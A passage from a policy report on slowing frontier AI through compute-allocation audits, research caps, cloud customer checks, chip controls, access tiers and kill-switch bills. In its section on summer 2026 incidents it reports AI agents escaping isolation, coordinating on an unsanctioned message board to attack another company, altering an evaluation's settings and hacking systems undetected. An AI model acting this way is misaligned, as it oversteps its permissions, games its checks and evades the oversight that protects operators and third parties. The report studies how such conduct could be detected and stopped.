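A licence that fixed only the size of a company's cluster would leave the company free to move chips from serving customers to research. A company could move a lot of chips this way, or in the other direction. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

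In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute ("verified compute allocation disclosures") and then limit the share that goes to capabilities research. They wrote the plan for companies to adopt, with regulation possibly following. An authority could make both the disclosures and the limit conditions of a cluster licence.

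The accounts would start with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. On a companion website of the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) specify what each entry should contain. For a research job, the entry would give the person responsible, the chip type, the hours used, the code and the data. If an AI agent had started the job, the entry would identify the agent so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments. For a customer's request, the entry would give the model that answered and whether the company later used the exchange for training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep it.

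The company would then convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing data and any internal use of AI that supports this work. The company would also count idle chips, such as spares and newly delivered racks, because otherwise it could hide forbidden work on machines that were supposedly switched off.

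The company would publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. The report would also include the company's estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest including the report at first in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

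They illustrate the effect of a limit with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The main attraction of this approach is that the company in the example keeps all its chips and serves far more customers. A licence that shrank the cluster would reduce both research and revenue.

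Auditing would be difficult once large sums depended on the result. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could report 15% while using 21%. Their main concerns include companies doing research on outside compute that doesn't appear in the accounts, and labelling capabilities research as something else. Staff might do this without executives knowing.

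These accounts matter for simpler licences too. An authority that approves each large training run has to know that no unapproved run is under way on chips it cannot see. Lifland therefore considers verified accounts necessary for almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips.

Anthropic has begun to release some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, presents compute allocation as one of three measures the public should be able to follow, and repeats the company's plan to admit outside evaluators. But what outside evaluators learn may not all become public. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, saying that this protected information that could help other developers. A licensing authority could avoid part of this problem by receiving the confidential evidence itself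 and publishing only the totals.

### How much a 15% cap might slow progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (rapid recursive self-improvement) by a year. They expect that a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable policy. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

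An earlier calculation by the AI Futures Project, for a stricter limit, illustrates the assumptions behind such estimates. The group assumed that the limit would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering, that 5% of compute would go to capabilities research, and that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research would. It then ran its forecasting model with the median parameters of two of its forecasters. People who expect automation to arrive later, or to matter less, would get different results from the same model.

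A simple calculation suggests that a year of delay is plausible. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute, as in the invented company, to 15% would leave it with about 23% of its previous compute. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then fall to about half speed if research labour stayed the same, so companies would have to comply with the cap for about two years to produce one year of delay. If AI did nearly all the research, progress would fall to about 23% of its previous speed, and the same delay would take about 16 months.

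A percentage cap also lets research compute grow as the company buys more chips. If total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, the capped company's research compute would return to its old level in about 13 months, though still far below what it would have been without the cap. An authority that wanted a firmer limit could cap the size of the cluster as well, or set the research limit in H100-equivalents.

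In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes instead a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax on research below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. The hard cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, and the tax for those that grow gradually with capability. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, also includes a cap on research compute. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that companies might avoid this cap by using models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

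### Telling safety work from capabilities work

A limit on capabilities research can only work as well as the definition of capabilities research it uses. Some cases are easy to classify, such as a training run for a larger model. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow human wishes, also helped turn language models into popular products. Methods for finding a model's errors can also make the model safer and more useful.

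Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This would make it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but companies might then avoid useful safety research because it would use up their allowance.

The AI Futures Project had suggested another solution in August. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research. A company could still use the safety research compute to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. The auditor would mostly have to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

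A company may refuse to test safety methods on its best models if publishing the results would reveal how it built them. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and begin with a minimum of about 5%, raising it if the research seemed useful and did not advance capabilities too much. Even 5% may be a noticeable change. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, and therefore a smaller share of its total compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

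The source of the compute for safety also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research, with a limit on how much service customers may lose. If the company takes the extra safety compute from customers and uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point.

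A licence condition might reduce risk considerably without slowing capabilities at all. But this result assumes that more safety research reliably makes AI safer, and the size of the benefit depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan also finds that committing compute to safety in advance has little downside unless the safety work advances capabilities, which brings back the problem of telling safety work from capabilities work.

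### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can easily pay for lawyers and auditors and wait a few months for approval, but a start-up may not survive the expense and delay. The risk to start-ups is greatest if an authority slows development by issuing only a few licences, because established companies could keep using theirs while new companies waited.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a high threshold exempts small companies, since no ordinary start-up has 101,000 H100s. This reply holds while the threshold stays high, but better algorithms create pressure to lower it, and many more companies could obtain a cluster of 800 H100s.

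Anthropic supports a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even though it is expected to bring more of the company's own models under supervision. This is some evidence against the suspicion that large companies support regulation only to shut out rivals. However, Anthropic would not necessarily lose more business because more of its models were supervised, and it can pay for compliance more easily than a small developer that the lower threshold would newly affect.

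Another concern is that officials could refuse licences to punish companies that the government dislikes. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits are safer in this respect than judgements about each company's risk, because the same limit would apply to every frontier company.

The same percentage cap would affect companies differently, though. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100s could use 150,000 for capabilities research, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000, so the leader would keep its tenfold advantage. The cap would be particularly difficult for a new company with few customers, which would have to rent out most of its chips, use them for safety research or leave them idle. Applying the cap only to frontier companies would spare most start-ups, and a progressive tax would put more of the burden on the largest research programmes.

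The application process can also limit favouritism. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies need control. The safeguards could include published criteria, a deadline for each decision, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. The authority could license every company that met the criteria, and slow progress by tightening the conditions for all of them at once.

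## How would controls on who may use chips and models work?

Access controls apply to many more people than cluster licences, which would bind a few large operators. They cover customers who rent or buy chips, people who use the models, and researchers who work on new methods. Governments have mostly used these controls to keep AI away from rivals and criminals rather than to slow the companies at the frontier.

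### Checks on customers who rent chips

A company that may not buy advanced chips can often rent them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US export controls still allowed Chinese companies to use chips through the cloud that they could not import. A November 2026 US rule has since restricted this practice by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

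Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer checks like those in banking. Such checks suit rented computing well because the provider can see how much a customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

A new customer would give the provider its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would look these people up in government registries and on sanctions lists. The customer would then explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for and whether it planned to rent them to others. The provider would report risky customers to the government, such as those whose funding source was unclear or who wanted far more computing power than today's leading models need.

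Egan and Heim also thought these checks could be useful against AI systems themselves, because a model that tried to rent computers to run copies of itself would have to pass as a legally registered company.

A customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim would rely on the provider's own usage records, and software can infer a good deal from these. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

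Checking every customer this thoroughly would waste effort, so the full checks would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of compute used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ operations per hour, so a customer would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 7 million chip-hours. The provider would get a warning at 50% of the threshold (3.5 million hours) and another at 80% (5.6 million). At 100%, a customer who had not passed the checks would lose access.

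The running total would include failed runs and experiments, which Egan and Heim estimate can raise a project's compute to two to four times that of the final training run. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on this total could therefore cover a developer whose final run used only 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

### What happens when a customer splits the job

Suppose a customer who wants to avoid the checks needs 7 million chip-hours, and rents 2,500 H100s from each of four providers.

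| Day | Chip-hours at each provider | Share of the threshold each provider sees | Share visible with pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 million | about 13% | 50% (first warning) |
| 23 | 1.4 million | 20% | 80% (second warning) |
| 29 | 1.75 million | 25% | 100% (access ends without checks) |

Without shared records, none of the four providers would ever get a warning. With them, the first would come halfway through the job.

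Splitting work across providers makes a single training run harder, but the customer could give each provider tasks that need little communication with the others, such as small experiments or synthetic data generation.

Antitrust law may restrict how competing providers pool records about their customers. Egan and Heim are somewhat hopeful, because US regulators have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This would identify shared customers, but someone would still have to add up the hours each customer used. A government office could identify shared customers and add up their hours if every provider reported to it.

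Pooled records would also fail if the customer used four different names. The beneficial-owner check is meant to catch this, but five partners who each held 20% of a shell company would all fall below the ownership threshold. The provider would then have to work out who controlled the company.

Ansari considers customer checks technically straightforward at any one provider, but expects the difficulty to come from customers who spread their work over several providers or countries. Banks have faced a similar problem. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, which is now a crime. Many banks also neglected to file reports for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, along with more evasion.

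### Limits on owning chips

Checks at cloud companies would not cover chips that people own themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore also proposes checking buyers, recording who holds each chip from the factory onwards, and verifying its location after the sale.

The US government already requires chipmakers to verify their customers and obtain proof that those customers verified their own. It introduced these rules in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Scott Alexander mentions them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay defending the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for regulating AI jointly with China. Plan A would require anyone who bought AI chips to register with the government, accept inspections and get permission before reselling them.

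The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed a stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

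Sixteen H100s running nonstop at 40% of their rated speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run the agreement would allow. But they would reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run requires approval, in only 18 days. The 16-chip limit would therefore be much better at preventing secret frontier models than secret experiments.

Neither plan would restrict ordinary laptops or phones today. Alexander notes that a single H100 costs about $40,000 and that many small chips make a poor substitute because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A's possible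 responses would be tradable production limits or a redesign that made consumer chips unable to train AI.

Readers who replied to the essay worried more about powerful home computers than about phones. Old servers eventually become cheap enough for enthusiasts, and a rule that required every buyer of an AI chip to register would also apply to second-hand buyers. Some readers doubted that chips could be redesigned to prevent AI training. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, so a redesigned chip might also be bad at games, unless it monitored what its owner was doing. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to design the best chip that fell just outside the rule. Defenders replied that specialised AI chips are easy to recognise from their specifications, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines.

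Alexander makes the stronger case about the hardware people own now. His answer about the future is weaker because it accounts for growth in hardware but not for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5% to 10% of the world's devices to train today would take 0.2% to 0.4% of them in three years. They think consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

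### Tiered access to models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it. Typically, the public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, while verified organisations get a stronger one. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to a handful of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered the public Fable, which it described as a safer version. OpenAI has a similar programme for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak.

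In June 2026 the US government took over some decisions about who may use AI models. President Trump signed an executive order that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if the developers agreed. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. That day the government also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, the less powerful model, stayed offline.

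The following month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) wrote that power was shifting from the companies to the government.

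Nobody has published the rules for these controls. Companies could join a "trusted partner" programme to use models before their release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand how it worked. In August, the White House finished its framework for testing models but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were choosing among companies with "No law. No process. No oversight."

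The benefit to security is also disputed. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks beyond those of models already available to the public, including Chinese ones. If that is right, the suspension inconvenienced American customers without keeping much from attackers. It may still have changed Anthropic's behaviour, since Alexander writes that the government allowed Fable's return only after the company promised further safeguards.

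Access tiers do not work for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy or force its owner to keep the safeguards. In July Alexander expected open-weight models to become as capable as Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months. Plan A would therefore forbid training new open-weight models after 2030. Without such a ban, restricted access delays misuse for about as long as open-weight developers take to catch up.

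### Distillation and the companies behind the frontier

Access to a strong model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its answers (distillation). On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building rival models. Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

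How much access controls would slow these companies depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation. Reuters reported that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, losing access would put the companies well behind, because they would have to rediscover the methods or make up the difference with compute, which they have less of. If distillation is only one of several factors, they would slow somewhat but keep advancing.

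A company can evade controls on distillation by spreading its queries over many accounts and resellers, much as it can divide a computing job to avoid detection. A large distillation project may also look much like a large business customer. Withholding a model altogether is more reliable, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, but it also denies the model to every legitimate user.

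None of this slows the leading developer, which can still use its own best model as a teacher, but it might make that developer more willing to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If followers could no longer learn from American models, the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead.

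### Restrictions on research

Controls on chips and models leave researchers free to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make their agreement harder to verify. They would exempt specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

Algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year on average, but a single discovery can bring a much larger gain. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that could make a safe threshold unsafe before regulators could change it. Researchers might also find an approach that needs few chips, in which case controls on compute would have little effect.

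A government could ban the publication of certain methods or ban work on them altogether. A publication ban would mainly slow followers, because the company that discovered a method could keep using it. Over time it might also slow the leaders somewhat, because they would no longer learn from one another's papers. A ban on the work itself would slow everyone, but it would be much harder for officials to check.

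Scher and colleagues think checking for forbidden research is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. These inspections would miss experiments below 10²² FLOP. The plan is already dated, because a human employee may not know everything that a company's AI agents have tried. Interviews would need support from logs of the agents' work, like those in Larsen and Dean's proposal for auditing compute.

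The objections to limiting free inquiry are serious, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Nobody can predict where a line of research will lead, so a ban broad enough to stop dangerous discoveries would also stop useful ones, possibly including methods for making AI safe. Secrecy would also make it harder for independent scientists to check what AI companies say about their systems. A government that tracks researchers and questions them about their work could use the same powers against its critics.

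Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that public reporting and limits on officials' authority would reduce the danger of abuse. They also argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse for freedom, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. But AI research is harder to control than nuclear weapons development. Building a bomb requires rare materials that governments can guard, while universities all over the world teach machine learning and a small experiment needs only a computer.

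Plan A takes the opposite approach and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, though not the weights, so that any company with enough compute could build something comparable. Its supporters want to keep power from concentrating in one or two companies. The plan can allow this openness because a shared limit on compute would hold everyone back. Without that limit, publication would help trailing companies catch up and give the leading ones more ideas. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals therefore has reason to keep research secret until they agree on a common limit.

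### When would the leading developers slow down?

Customer checks could slow a leading developer if it rents its chips and has to meet a condition to get them. Egan and Heim suggest that a cloud provider could refuse large amounts of compute to a company that had not adopted mandatory safety practices. The check would then work much like a licence enforced by the cloud provider. Many providers would dislike having to enforce it. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so refusing Anthropic compute would mean turning away one of Amazon's most important customers. The scheme would also miss developers that run their own data centres, so Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending it to computing that large technology companies use in-house.

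The model restrictions of June 2026 covered only releases and customers. Such limits would have to apply to a developer's own staff to slow the developer, for instance through the waiting period the AI Futures Project has proposed for models used in AI research.

Restricting customers could temporarily speed up research. Suppose a company uses 70% of its compute for research and 30% to serve customers, and a government order halves its customer traffic. If the company moved the idle chips to research, its research compute would grow by about a fifth. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 9% faster with the same research labour. If the order lasted long enough to reduce the company's income, it would eventually slow research because the company would have less money to buy chips.

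## Which levers act before harm, and which only after it?

Most levers can serve as either prevention or emergency response, depending on how a government designs them, although people tend to think of licensing as prevention and a kill switch as an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) illustrates the difference with fire-resistant building codes, which keep fires from starting, and fire escapes, which limit the losses. The paper is mostly about preventive measures, while the kill-switch bills of 2026 mostly provide ways to limit losses.

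### From chip purchase to incident

The table follows a frontier model from the purchase of its chips to an accident. Most of the levers are still proposals, so the last column describes how they would work.

| Stage | Levers that could act | What officials can know by then | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Export controls, registration of buyers | Who is buying, and how many chips | Restricted exports stay blocked, other sales go ahead |
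| Cluster construction | Cluster licence | Location, size and owner | The cluster may not operate |
| Training | Approval of large runs, customer checks, chip off-switch | Planned compute and expected abilities | The run may not start, and chips stop when their authorisation lapses |
| Internal use | Limits on research compute, waiting periods for new models | Test results and logs of the model's work | The company carries on within whatever limits already exist |
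| Release | Testing, tiered access | Most of what the model can do | The release goes ahead unless a law requires approval |
| Incident | Emergency shutdown, suspension of customers, withdrawal of a licence | What the system did, if anyone noticed | The system keeps running |

Officials can prevent the most harm at the start of this timeline, but that is also when they know the least about a project. A company that buys 25,000 chips might use them to train a frontier model or to serve customers. The evidence is much better after an incident, but some of the damage has already happened. A government that relies on the early stages will therefore restrict some harmless projects, and one that relies on the late stages will sometimes act too late.

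A company's internal use of a new model, before release, is the easiest stage to overlook. By then the authority has approved the cluster, and perhaps the training run, but release controls do not apply yet. Only rules written in advance for this stage, such as a cap on research compute, would restrict how the company uses the model.

### Whether the default is on or off

A chip off-switch acts before harm occurs because the chip stops unless someone renews its authorisation. An emergency shutdown leaves the system running until someone notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the people who can stop it.

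The same chip off-switch could be slow in an emergency. Suppose each authorisation lasts 30 days, and officials learn of a danger on day ten. If they can only refuse the next renewal, the chips will keep working for another 20 days. Daily renewal would cut the wait to 24 hours at most, but a fault in the renewal system would then stop harmless work sooner too. If officials renewed every authorisation automatically unless somebody objected, the chips would keep working until somebody noticed the danger and objected.

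Licensing acts before harm when a company must wait for approval. Withdrawing a licence is reactive and requires evidence that something has gone wrong since approval. Yearly renewal helps, but a problem that appears in the second month could go unaddressed for ten more unless the authority can withdraw the licence early.

Access controls can also act both before and after harm. A cloud provider checks a customer before renting out chips, and can suspend the account later if the customer misuses the chips.

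### Where an emergency shutdown can act

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain that a kill switch can be placed at several "intervention levels", from the hardware and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. The owner may not be the company that developed the model. For example, a cloud provider can disconnect chips that a developer rents.

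Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions are more likely to stop a system whose location is uncertain, but they also stop more unrelated work.

The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account, or a network operator can block the criminal's network address. An AI agent that has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge may be running on computers with different owners, who may need to act together to stop it.

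Whoever issues an order therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them. Somebody must then check that the action worked. Without preparation, these questions could take hours to answer, and software agents can do a lot in that time.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the disclosure. PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill lists it as in committee. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require kill switches.

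The House bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Assuming, for illustration, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7×10²⁵ FLOP. Like any fixed threshold, this one would weaken as algorithms improved, and cheaper computing would weaken it further, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed it in the annual updates the bill provides for.

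Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. It would have 90 days to write the rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the shutdown controls before they had the guidance.

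Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct would qualify if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. Three other kinds of event would qualify even if they hurt no one: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of the system's abilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An order could therefore come after an incident but before serious harm.

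The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. A failure to answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

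Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Anthropic's computing bill was nearly $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the larger fine would be less than a fifth of that. A very profitable company might pay the fine for a while. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably be a stronger threat.

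### California's order and recommendations

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required frontier developers to build in shutdown capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave officials until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch for frontier models that an independent organisation would repeatedly test. The order did not itself require companies to build one.

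Newsom published the advice on 18 November, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The advice recommends that companies develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

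None of this was law by 5 December 2026. Legislators could propose bills when they returned on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

Checking the switches may take longer than passing the law. Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 to set the criteria for organisations that want to do the checking. The auditors' independence is another problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The state's advisers therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own.

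### How the proposals fit the incidents of summer 2026

**Detection was often too slow for an emergency shutdown to prevent much harm.** Newsom's order describes agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". During that time, nobody has a reason to press the switch.

Faster reporting would help only a little. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. The state's advisers want to shorten the 15 days to 48 hours. If a company takes 60 days to discover an attack and the deadline runs from discovery, officials would learn of it after 62 days instead of 75. Better monitoring inside the company could save far more time by detecting attacks sooner.

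**The companies themselves could usually have stopped the systems.** OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype in July without a government order, so a state power to act when a company refuses would have added little. Hugging Face could have blocked connections to its own systems, but the agents could still have attacked someone else.

The attack does show why a switch's design matters. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Closing one agent's session would have left hundreds of others running. Also in July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed an evaluation's settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A shutdown system would need to run on machines that the agents cannot reach.

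**A shutdown could have disrupted very little or quite a lot, depending on its breadth.** An internal evaluation has no customers, so OpenAI could have ended it and lost little besides the results. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, according to DW, and OpenAI had given about 20 approved customers access to it in June. Shutting down that model everywhere would have cut them off, and disconnecting a data centre would have stopped every other job in the building.

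Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was the closest thing to a full shutdown that summer. The directive behind it was aimed only at foreign nationals, but the suspension cut off everyone, including cyber defenders. Being able to separate groups of users could have made the response much narrower.

The House bill may not cover the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", an exemption James (2026) also noted in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test. The government could answer that the test effectively ended when the agents broke into another company's computers. The bill does not settle this, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

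The same question could arise over Anthropic. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

The House bill may also miss unreleased models. It covers a company only if the company offers a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. If officials applied this test separately to each model, it would exclude OpenAI's unreleased prototype and every model in its first year. The prototype could be covered if one model's revenue were enough to bring all of a company's large systems under the bill. The department could choose this broader reading when it updates the definitions, but Congress could easily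 clarify the rule in the bill itself. Congress could also limit the testing exemption to tests that stay contained.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But if California also created its own shutdown power, a company might receive different federal and state orders about the same incident.

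Their objection about evidence is harder to answer, because the House bill requires a determination that an incident has occurred but sets no standard of proof. A company would get notice and a chance at a hearing before a fine, but a shutdown order could come without either. These omissions may be necessary for a fast response, but they also make it easier to issue a mistaken or politically motivated order.

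Loss of control is especially hard to establish. There is no agreed method for evaluating it, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out in comments on a proposed federal framework. The company also holds most of the evidence, such as logs of what its agents did. Officials could subpoena these records, but in an emergency they would probably need evaluators who already had access.

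The amount of evidence needed should depend on how disruptive the order is. If stopping a system would cost C and could prevent harm worth H, the order makes sense when the probability that it prevents the harm is greater than C ÷ H. Suppose the possible harm is $100 million, the damage threshold in the House bill. Suspending a few accounts, at a cost of $100,000, would be worthwhile if that probability were above 0.1%. A full shutdown that cost $50 million would need a probability above 50%. If the possible harm were much larger, even a full shutdown would be justified on fairly weak evidence. Officials will rarely know these numbers well, but the comparison is a good reason to prepare narrow actions that they can use early.

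### The case for a tested stop

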